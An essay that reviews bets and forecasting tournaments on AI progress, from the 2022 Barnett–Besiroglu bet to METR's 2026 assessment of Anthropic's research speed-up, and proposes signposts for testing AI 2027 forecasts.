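In April 2022 a post on LessWrong gave a probability of more than 30% that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, called this strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. They would win if at most one of seven things happened by the deadline, which was either January 1, 2026, at even odds, or January 1, 2030, at 3 to 1 in their favour.

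| Condition | What Barnett later thought of it |
|---|---|
| More than 80% in every subject of the MMLU exam | guessing scores 25%, and the trend pointed past 90% within a few years |
| One training run using 10^30 calculations, or $1 billion of computing at cloud prices | the existing trend would meet this in another three and a half years |
| More than 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | about 80% of the problems were routine |
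| More than 80% on the hardest APPS coding problems, at the first attempt | a program could pass the tests without being correct |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | gold may be easier to win than he had heard |
| A robot that washes and puts away dishes about as fast as a person | still a sound prediction |
| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving system | most people drive much further than that in their lives |

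Two people took the bet. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 deadline.

A few months later a Google model did unexpectedly well on MATH. Barnett had taken other people's word for the benchmark's difficulty, and when he finally downloaded the problems he found that many were simple. The previous best score, 6.9%, had come from a version of GPT-2, which was already old. He cut his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. He conceded in March 2023, almost three years before the first deadline, and Besiroglu conceded that December.

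They conceded early, so nobody had to rule on the exact wording. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the olympiad in July 2025, but some of the other conditions could have caused arguments. The MMLU condition covered 57 subjects, including virology, where the answer key has many errors. The terms also excluded any AI system that had seen test questions in training, and outsiders can rarely check this.

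### What the loss showed

Barnett and Besiroglu forecast slow progress and treated that forecast as refuted well before its window closed. Few skeptics of short timelines, or believers in them, have done the same. But their loss is weaker evidence that AGI is near than that progress was faster than they forecast.

While defending the offer, one of them argued that the seven tasks would be trivial for AGI and very easy for AI only a few steps short of it. If so, failing to meet the bet's conditions would have been much stronger evidence that AGI was far away than meeting them would be that it was close. Suppose AI had a 95% chance of meeting them if AGI was near, and a 60% chance if AGI was decades away. Meeting them would favour "near" by only 1.6 to 1, but failing to meet them would have favoured "decades away" by 8 to 1.

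Some readers didn't accept even that much. One wrote that an AGI could become dictator of every country without being able to wash dishes. The original poster said that only the MMLU and APPS conditions looked likely in the world he had imagined.

Barnett did change his mind about AGI, by an amount that depended on the definition. If AGI meant scoring very highly on college exams, his median moved over two years from about 2030 to 2025. If it meant radically transforming the human condition, his median moved from about 2070 to 2047, and he still expected regulation, war or other setbacks to cause delays. When a reader told him to go further and adopt the original post's window of 2025 to 2029, Barnett replied that his basic model had not changed.

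A comment on the prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gives two reasons for the loss: "my AI timelines were simply too long", and the bettors had not thought carefully about the milestones. The second reason limits how much anyone should infer about AI timelines from the loss. A skeptic with the same view of AGI could have extended the existing trends, seen that they would meet several of the bet's conditions, and refused to offer it.

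The odds also revealed less about the bettors' beliefs than they seemed to. Barnett said he expected to lose the 2030 bet, but at 3 to 1 he needed only a 25% chance of winning for it to be worthwhile, while Helm-Burger needed to be more than 75% confident of winning. Someone who agreed with the original post's "more than 30%" could therefore have consistently refused the bet, although Barnett and Besiroglu replied that such a person should assign a much higher probability to the bet's conditions because they fell so far short of AGI.

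One would-be taker asked to cancel the bet if the major AI companies deliberately slowed down. Another reader asked him whether OpenAI had already done so by testing GPT-4 for months before release, and he wasn't sure. The AI 2027 authors' forecasts now depend on a similar condition, so the same argument could arise on a larger scale.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

The best-known open bet is between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on December 30, 2024, lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. They describe four tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do.

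| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | follow a new film and discuss its plot; do the same with a new novel; write engaging obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert |
| The most proficient people | write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; translate published mathematical proofs into a form that software can check |

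The loser gives money to a charity that the winner chooses. Brundage would give $20,000 and Marcus $2,000. Both have promised to donate their stakes whatever happens, so the bet decides only who picks the charity. At those odds, Brundage needs to be more than 91% confident of winning. Marcus and Brundage warn readers not to infer Marcus's confidence from the odds.

Marcus wins if AI fails at least three of the ten tasks. Even if AI can do all six of the easier ones, Brundage still needs two of the other four. Translating proofs looks the most promising, since OpenAI has already published machine-checked proofs. He would also need the judges to rule that AI could produce a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay or a Nobel-calibre discovery with little or no human help.

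Those judges will have a lot of discretion, because they have to decide what is feasible for about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task, even if nobody has tried it. This protects Brundage from losing because a task had no commercial value, but it also means the judges must imagine what an untested system could do. Marcus and Brundage have already softened the mathematics task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. It now covers only proofs that build on mathematics already in formal libraries, and AI must translate 20 out of 20.

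In December 2026 the bet is still undecided. Marcus wrote at the end of 2025 that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, "or maybe any". In May 2026, he still used the film task in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* as an example of something that METR's time horizons don't measure. His latest count is "approximately zero". His counts don't bind the judges, who may take months after the deadline to decide.

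An early Metaculus forecast on *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, from 54 forecasters, gave Marcus an 83% chance. If Brundage put his own chance of winning at 91%, compared with the crowd's 17%, a win for Marcus would favour the crowd's forecast by about 9 to 1, and a win for Brundage would favour his own by more than 5 to 1. Either result would be informative because the two forecasts differ so much on one question with one deadline. Marcus and Brundage also agreed beforehand that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, the "G" in AGI, which makes it harder for Marcus to dismiss them afterwards.

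### Money before the end of the world

Ordinary bets don't work for someone who expects AI to kill everyone, because nobody would be left to pay or collect the winnings. They also work badly for someone who expects AI to make everyone rich, because an extra $1,000 would hardly matter. Even without a catastrophe, Helm-Burger had to risk $1,500 for years to gain $500, a return of less than 4% a year if he was certain to win. Refusing such terms is therefore weak evidence that someone doesn't believe in short timelines.

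The skeptic can solve this by paying first. The believer can then spend the money while it is still useful, and repays a larger sum if the predicted event hasn't happened by the deadline. The economist Bryan Caplan has such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI will cause human extinction. According to a reader of Barnett and Besiroglu, Caplan pays Yudkowsky in advance and collects if the world has survived to January 1, 2030.

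*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a larger bet, for €10,000, that runs to the end of 2027. The comments below the post discuss a bet in which the believer receives a sum at once and later repays double. Colbourn wrote there that he would have preferred a deadline five years away, but made an exception to get the first bet of its kind agreed.

This arrangement is a loan that the borrower does not expect to repay. Doubling a sum over five years amounts to paying about 15% interest a year, and a shorter contract implies a higher rate. A believer who instead borrowed €10,000 from a bank at 10% for five years would owe about €16,100 if the world survived, compared with €20,000 under the bet. If the world ended, he would owe nothing under either. The bank loan is cheaper however likely he thinks extinction is, so accepting the bet shows little about his beliefs unless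 he can't borrow more cheaply. Colbourn said the only loans he could get charged around 10%, and that this might rise above 15%.

The lender also has to trust the borrower, who expects never to repay and may have spent everything by the deadline. Collateral would protect the lender, but it can defeat the purpose of borrowing. A commenter told Colbourn that if he had to lock up twice the amount he received, he would do better to donate his own money to PauseAI, a campaign group.

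If humanity is still alive in January 2028, Colbourn will lose the bet, but that will not refute a forecast of AGI by 2027, because AGI could have arrived without causing extinction. A bet on extinction tests the forecast of AGI and the forecast of its consequences together, so a loss can't show which was wrong.

### A tournament from 2022

Forecasting tournaments put the same questions to many people and score everyone, whereas bets involve a few people who choose their opponents and terms. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and other subjects. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the questions had answers.

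The forecasters had greatly underestimated AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each result favours the experts, by between about 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. The four results aren't independent, because improvements in language models raised all four scores. The combined ratio is therefore probably much closer to that for a single question than to the roughly 65 to 1 that multiplying all four would give.

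Experts may also have been more accurate than superforecasters on AI partly because they tend to expect fast progress in their own fields. On green technology, the same tendency made them less accurate. Superforecasters expected direct air capture to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2024 and domain experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat either of two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

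The institute had hoped to learn whether people who predict near-term events well share a view of distant risks. The correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk were all close to zero, so nobody can use these scores to tell which side is more credible on whether AI threatens humanity.

One question, which closes in 2030, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1. The result also depends on one man's opinion, although he was named in advance.

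### Following the same people

The same institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. Unlike AI Impacts' surveys, it polls the same people repeatedly over three years, so it can show who changes their mind. Its members include computer scientists, superforecasters and members of the public.

The panel has again been too slow on benchmarks. Todd, who joined it in August 2025, compares his forecasts and the panel's with what happened:

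| Measure | Most forecasters | Todd | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, end of 2026 | lower than Todd | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test, end of 2026 | lower than Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | – | 5.7% |

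The median forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* were low, but individual forecasts varied a lot. The most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030.

An early LEAP report also misdescribed one of its questions. The critic titotal explained the mistake and the institute corrected it, according to the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The question had asked panelists to predict what the panel would later say, not how likely an outcome was. Someone who gives rapid progress a 30% chance might predict that almost no panelists will report rapid progress, because that is the most likely result. Reading her answer as a probability would make her seem far more skeptical than she is.

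In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert put AGI at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047, if it arrives this century. Superforecasters had predicted slower progress on AI benchmarks than experts did in the 2022 tournament, but their AGI date here was slightly earlier.

### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI reviewed forecasts from a different group, 421 people who answered an online survey about what AI would do in 2025. Most had found the survey through X or the newsletter of AI Digest, which ran it. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the survey mostly tested people with short timelines.

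| Measure at the end of 2025 | Start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
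| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Survey respondents did well on most of the benchmarks, though OpenAI's o3 arrived while the survey was open and gave later respondents a better starting point on two of them. The median revenue forecast was barely half the actual figure. The starting revenue figure was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that this explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling from the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

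Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For RE-Bench, 87% of the ranges contained it, so respondents were slightly underconfident. For revenue, only 58% did, so they were much too confident.

They also underestimated how soon OpenAI would rate its own models as a higher risk for biological and chemical weapons, giving that a 30% chance. They expected public alarm too soon.

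Individual forecasters have overestimated the pace of progress by much more. *2025 in AI predictions*, a post that grades other people's forecasts, includes Aidan McLau's 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. It also includes Victor Taelin's offer to bet up to 100,000 that his company, HOC, would have AGI by the end of that year. He defined AGI as an algorithm that proved theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he did. Neither prediction came true by the end of 2025, though OpenAI claimed to have solved a Millennium problem about nine months after McLau's deadline.

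### Too slow by decades

The largest error among forecasts that were too slow also concerns mathematics. The median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected a result like OpenAI's proof in about 2054, which was 28 years too late if the proof stands.

The date was odd even when researchers gave it. In the same survey, the 50% date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, and solving famous mathematical problems is one of those tasks. Together, these answers imply that AI would outdo people at everything twelve years before it solved one of those problems. Respondents probably thought about each question separately, picturing superhuman difficulty when asked about the mathematical problems and ordinary work when asked about every task.

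Todd explains more precisely why his own forecasts were too slow. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. At a steady exponential pace, a score that doubles from 2% to 4% can later double from 10% to 20% in the same time, but he had expected something more like 10% to 12%.

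He may have overcorrected on revenue. His median forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic together had passed $100 billion in July. Company leaders' forecasts were generally a little too fast, so he suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months.

Yearly forecasts have revealed errors even sooner. A METR researcher made predictions for 2026 in mid-January, and the next month she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her software forecasts already felt "much too conservative". *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a design for such forecasts. In each of five categories, the forecaster names one task she thinks AI has about an 80% chance of doing by year's end and a harder one with about a 20% chance. If she is well calibrated, AI should do about four of the five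 easier tasks and one of the five harder ones, so the results can reveal both overestimates and underestimates.

### Faster AI, much the same economy

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on economic growth and employment by 2026, and they were right. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Richard Hanania credits people in the AI industry with predicting that AI would improve very quickly, but asks, "Where is the growth? The job loss?"

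The lack of large economic effects is weaker evidence for skeptics than this suggests. Todd expects AGI far sooner than most economists do, but he also predicted that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while. If a skeptic and someone who expects AGI soon both gave a 90% chance that AI would have no large economic effects in 2026, then seeing none favours neither of them and counts only against people who forecast disruption by now.

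Part of the gap comes from what benchmarks measure. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench has tidy tasks with quick feedback, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many pieces of work at once. A forecaster can therefore predict the score correctly but misjudge how much research AI can do. Naam argues that tests with clear right answers leave out the messiness of real work, even in computing. Revenue is a better sign of usefulness because customers are paying, but it can grow fivefold from a small base and still be tiny compared with the whole economy.

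The 2025 survey tests more directly whether benchmark forecasts can settle an argument about AGI. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those with longer timelines. The group with longer timelines was slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Epoch AI's explanation is that people can agree about benchmarks and disagree about AGI. It gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median forecast for AGI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. One important difference between them is how much they think can be inferred from high benchmark scores about how close AGI is. If AI saturated every benchmark in the survey, Erdil might still have no reason to change his AGI forecast.

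People who both expect slower progress than "AGI 2027" implies also bet against each other. Remmelt and Marcus's (not Gary Marcus) *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a bet on whether AI revenue will collapse by the end of 2026. Remmelt gives this about a 25% chance, and his opponent about 4%. Neither result would do much to settle when AGI will arrive.

Barnett had chosen benchmarks in 2022 because they were neutral. Some people expect AI to transform the economy gradually before AGI, and others expect almost no economic effect until AGI suddenly appears, but both groups expect high benchmark scores first. That made the bet acceptable to both groups, but it also meant the result couldn't show which was right.

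A bet on AI's effects would test the real disagreement more directly. Freddie deBoer proposed one in 2026 in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, complaining that betting had become the only way to get people to take skepticism seriously. His wager covers three years, so it could not be fully settled before 2029.

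## What could count against the 2027 forecasts before 2027 ends?

Slow progress on real research tasks would be the strongest evidence against the 2027 forecasts, and could be visible by the middle of the year. The AI 2027 authors expect a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027, mainly because METR estimated in November that AI was greatly speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic has kept most of the evidence for that estimate private, and the best public evidence, from OpenAI and Google, is much less dramatic.

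### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of METR's report, puts the effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on training, staff numbers and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased Anthropic models. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

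The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score for each AI model. METR found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the old rate, Anthropic would have needed about two years to make the last year's progress.

That interval doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of method. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other methods of analysis, and its estimate was 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The first explanation suggests that 1.9 is too high,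 and the second that 1.4 is too low.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which fits the AI 2027 authors' figure of 1.7 for the effect of AI alone. But if the all-developer figure of 1.4 is right, the same 80% gives only 1.3, the top of the range Ryan Greenblatt expected for 2026 before he read the report and changed his mind.

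METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* cites work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Both findings could be right, because a company can also spend more on staff and experiments.

METR saw no shortage of computing power, data or new algorithms that would stop progress in the next twelve months. This may be the most important finding for the 2027 forecasts, but METR does not have much confidence in it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's understanding of these possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

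### What outsiders can check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining the speed-up would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

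Until someone publishes more, outsiders mostly have to decide how far to trust METR, which has been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support the report's conclusion. In November, METR said that the public version of the next such report, from August, "overall understates the level of acceleration", as KSL reported.

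The August report shows what readers can miss when a company publishes only its conclusion. Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR (2026), in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

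There are also reasons for caution about METR. One team member discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. I think these disclosures make METR more credible, but they don't let anyone repeat its analysis.

Outsiders can check scores for released models, but these are weaker evidence of acceleration. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR got 1.9 by adding newer models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi Mowshowitz, who was not surprised by METR's conclusion, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

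Some of this private evidence could become public during 2027. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October 2026. If it releases and identifies them, anyone with access can test them. Their scores would count against METR's estimate if they were close to the old trend and support it if they were on the steeper one.

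Another public clue is Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put this figure into several economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumed that each line was as useful and concise as before, which is doubtful when AI makes code so easy to write. He notes that others at METR disagree with him.

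Employees' own estimates are even less reliable. In informal polls, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

Anthropic could make its secret evidence more useful without revealing it now. It could publish a cryptographic hash of METR's full report and release the report itself in 2028. The hash is a short code that would change if anyone altered a word of the report, so readers could confirm that they were seeing what METR wrote in 2026. They could then compare the report with what had happened since.

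### Sixteen minutes of real work

Ramez Naam bases his case against the fast forecasts on tasks that researchers at AI companies actually gave to AI. OpenAI published success rates by task length in September and extended them in November, and Google published similar figures for a single period. Naam calculates from these figures that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on capability indexes and METR's benchmark are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

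Part of the gap comes from how each side measures a task's length. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, but an expert in the task's field might be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's researchers are experts in their own work, so if the full factor of ten applied, the gap at OpenAI would shrink from 33 times to about three.

The tasks also differ in kind. METR needs tasks that a computer can score, which favours clear instructions and definite answers. Researchers at OpenAI ask for whatever they need, and some of their requests are ambiguous or impossible. If one request in five were impossible, even a perfect AI system could not succeed on more than 80% of them, whatever the task length. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for such requests and for faulty tools.

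OpenAI's mix of tasks also changes as AI improves, and OpenAI reports that its researchers increasingly hand over higher-level and longer work. If they start giving AI harder one-hour tasks, its success rate on one-hour tasks could stay flat even as it becomes more capable. METR's benchmark has a milder version of this problem. When METR (2026) updated its tasks in January, it acknowledged that the new set probably reflected a slightly different trend.

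A gap in task length would matter less if both measures were growing equally fast. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if task length doubles every four months, real work is about 20 months behind the benchmark. Naam's more damaging claim is that real-task horizons are growing far more slowly than the forecasts imply, which would widen the gap every month. But his comparison covers only June to October 2026, and OpenAI restricted its research systems during part of that time, so another year of data would be much more convincing.

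METR and Naam could both be right about the present. METR was told that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people and makes few fully autonomous contributions. A researcher who gives an AI system thirty 15-minute tasks a day could get far more done without leaving it to work alone for a week. So Naam's figures are weak evidence against METR's estimate.

They are stronger evidence against a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, because such a system has to work without human researchers. Suppose it needs 80% success on real tasks that take a working month, or about 167 hours. Going from 16 minutes to 167 hours takes a little over nine doublings. If 16 minutes is the figure for October 2026, task length would have to double about every six and a half weeks to reach a month by the end of 2027.

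The forecast could still come true if horizons grow faster as AI improves itself, or if many AI agents checking one another can finish projects that a single agent can't. Either way, it depends on a sharp change in the trend for real work, and that change should be visible well before December.

### Signposts for 2027

The table compares what the fast forecast and a slower view imply. Daggers mark values I calculated or inferred, which the forecasters should replace with their own, preferably in January.

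| Measure | Fast forecast | Slower view | When readable | Are the data public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of work done with AI, compared with none, as workers report it | 4.3 times† | 2.5 times | March 2027, if METR repeats its survey | yes, but self-reported |
| AI's effect on the pace of progress at Anthropic | at least 2.2 times† | about 1.3 times† | May 2027 | mostly private |
| Length of real tasks at OpenAI, 80% success | 11 hours† | 35 minutes† | June 2027 | only as company summaries |
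| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads | most by mid-2027, nearly all by December | under half in June† | June and December 2027 | only as company summaries |
| Rise in the best public ECI score over a year | 27 points† | 14 points† | September 2027 | yes |
| Growth of METR's time horizons over a year | at least 10 times† | about 3 times† | December 2027, if still measurable | yes |
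| Hiring of AI researchers at leading companies | slows sharply late in the year† | continues† | all year | job advertisements yes, staff numbers mostly no |

Workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. They forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The estimated gain over working without AI therefore grew from 0.3 to 1.0 in a year. If it grows by the same factor again, the March 2027 figure will be 4.3 times.

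**AI's effect on progress.** Lifland and colleagues tested simulated futures in which AI multiplied the pace of progress by 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. Another increase of 0.5 would bring the multiplier to 2.2 in May 2027. The slower value comes from the all-developer estimate. METR or another outside group would probably have to repeat the assessment for a credible figure.

**Real tasks.** The fast value assumes a doubling every six and a half weeks, and the slower one assumes a doubling every seven months, which was METR's long-run trend. The two values differ by a factor of about 18, so this signpost could be useful even with considerable measurement error. If OpenAI reports about half an hour in June, that will be strong evidence against the forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Even a doubling every four months would give only about an hour.

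**AI's share of research.** Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of the year. Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. If that share kept rising at the same rate, it would pass 50% in February 2027, so reaching 50% would be only modest evidence for the fast forecast. Failing to reach it by June would be a clearer sign that the remaining work is harder to automate. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and it could change its rating method.

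Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its public index, the ECI, had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Multiplying that rate by Anthropic's acceleration of 1.9 times gives about 27 points a year. This conversion is rough because Anthropic's index and earlier growth rate differ from Epoch's. Slow growth in public scores would count less against the forecast if outside evaluators confirmed that a company had a much stronger unreleased model.

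In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the growth of time horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computation. Whether growth slows would be a good indicator if METR could still measure it. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A score above the top of the scale can't distinguish a horizon of a week from one of a year, and neither side should count a missing measurement as a success.

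Hiring is weak evidence by itself. A company that had a Superhuman AI Researcher would need few people to produce research, but it might keep its staff to set priorities and supervise the AI. A company might also cut staff because it had run short of money. Still, a company that recruits hundreds of ordinary researchers in late 2027 probably doesn't expect to replace them within weeks.

A single strong model could improve most of these seven signposts at once, so they are not independent tests. But they do test different steps of the argument. High index scores with short real-task horizons would favour Naam's view. Long real-task horizons with little effect on the pace of progress would suggest that something else, such as computing power for experiments, was holding research back.

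One of the methods behind AI 2027 can be tested even earlier. Its filtered simulations gave a median of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. If no such system exists by the end of that month, the result will favour, by about 2 to 1, a rival forecaster who thought its arrival by then almost impossible. The other methods gave later dates, so the authors could drop the simulations and keep the forecast, but they should then say that this method failed.

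### When a company slows down

AI 2027 forecasts a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The condition is reasonable, but it sets no threshold for "substantial". AI companies already pause some of their work, so defenders of the forecast could blame almost any miss on a pause.

OpenAI's deliberate restrictions on its Astra model in August 2026 show the difficulty. Researchers moved most of the computing power this freed to other models, and OpenAI found that the total used in the training workloads it analysed was largely unchanged. By that measure, the restrictions hardly slowed OpenAI's research as a whole.

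A call for a slowdown is not a slowdown either, as Anthropic's pace in October showed after Dario Amodei's appeal in September.

Forecasters can prevent most arguments about the condition by recording a few things before any pause begins:

- **Which companies count.** A pause at one company is a poor excuse if a rival was equally close and carried on.
- **How large the cut must be.** A reasonable threshold would be a fall of at least a quarter in total research computing power for at least two months. Moving computers from one model to another would not count.
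- **What makes it deliberate.** The company or government should give safety as its reason when the pause starts. A shortage of chips, a failed training run or a change of product plans would not count.
- **Who decides.** Someone other than the forecaster and the company should judge, with access to the company's computing records.
- **How much time it adds.** If a company halves its research computing for four months, the forecast could get two more months. A two-week pause like OpenAI's would add nothing, because it is shorter than the two-month minimum.

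The threshold of a quarter is arbitrary, but choosing it in January is better than choosing a sensible one after a miss. The extra time is also approximate. Researchers can keep thinking during a pause and test their ideas faster afterwards, so the true delay may be shorter than calculated.

The forecaster should also record every signpost on the day a pause starts. Suppose governments stop large training runs in August 2027, after the June figures have come in close to the slower view. The forecaster could then blame the pause for the lack of a Superhuman AI Researcher in December, but not for the low June figures. If the June figures had matched the fast forecast, the forecaster would have a much stronger case that the pause caused the miss.

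Even with clear rules, the condition can distort the record against people who expect fast progress. A slowdown is more likely if AI is advancing alarmingly fast. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive by the end of 2027 if nobody intervened. Suppose also that governments or companies would intervene in 60% of the cases where it was on course to arrive and 10% of the cases where it wasn't. They would then leave development alone in 65% of all cases, and the system would arrive in only 31% of those:

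(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.20/0.65 ≈ 31%

A forecaster who correctly said "50% if nobody intervenes" would therefore look overconfident if graders discarded every year with a slowdown. She should say whether she means the chance of arrival if somebody *prevented* a slowdown (50% here) or the chance of arrival in a year when no slowdown *happens* (31%).

She can avoid the problem by also publishing an unconditional forecast. If the system never arrives when someone intervenes, her overall chance that it arrives by the end of 2027 is 0.65 × 31%, or about 20%. Anyone can score that forecast in January 2028, whether or not a company paused.
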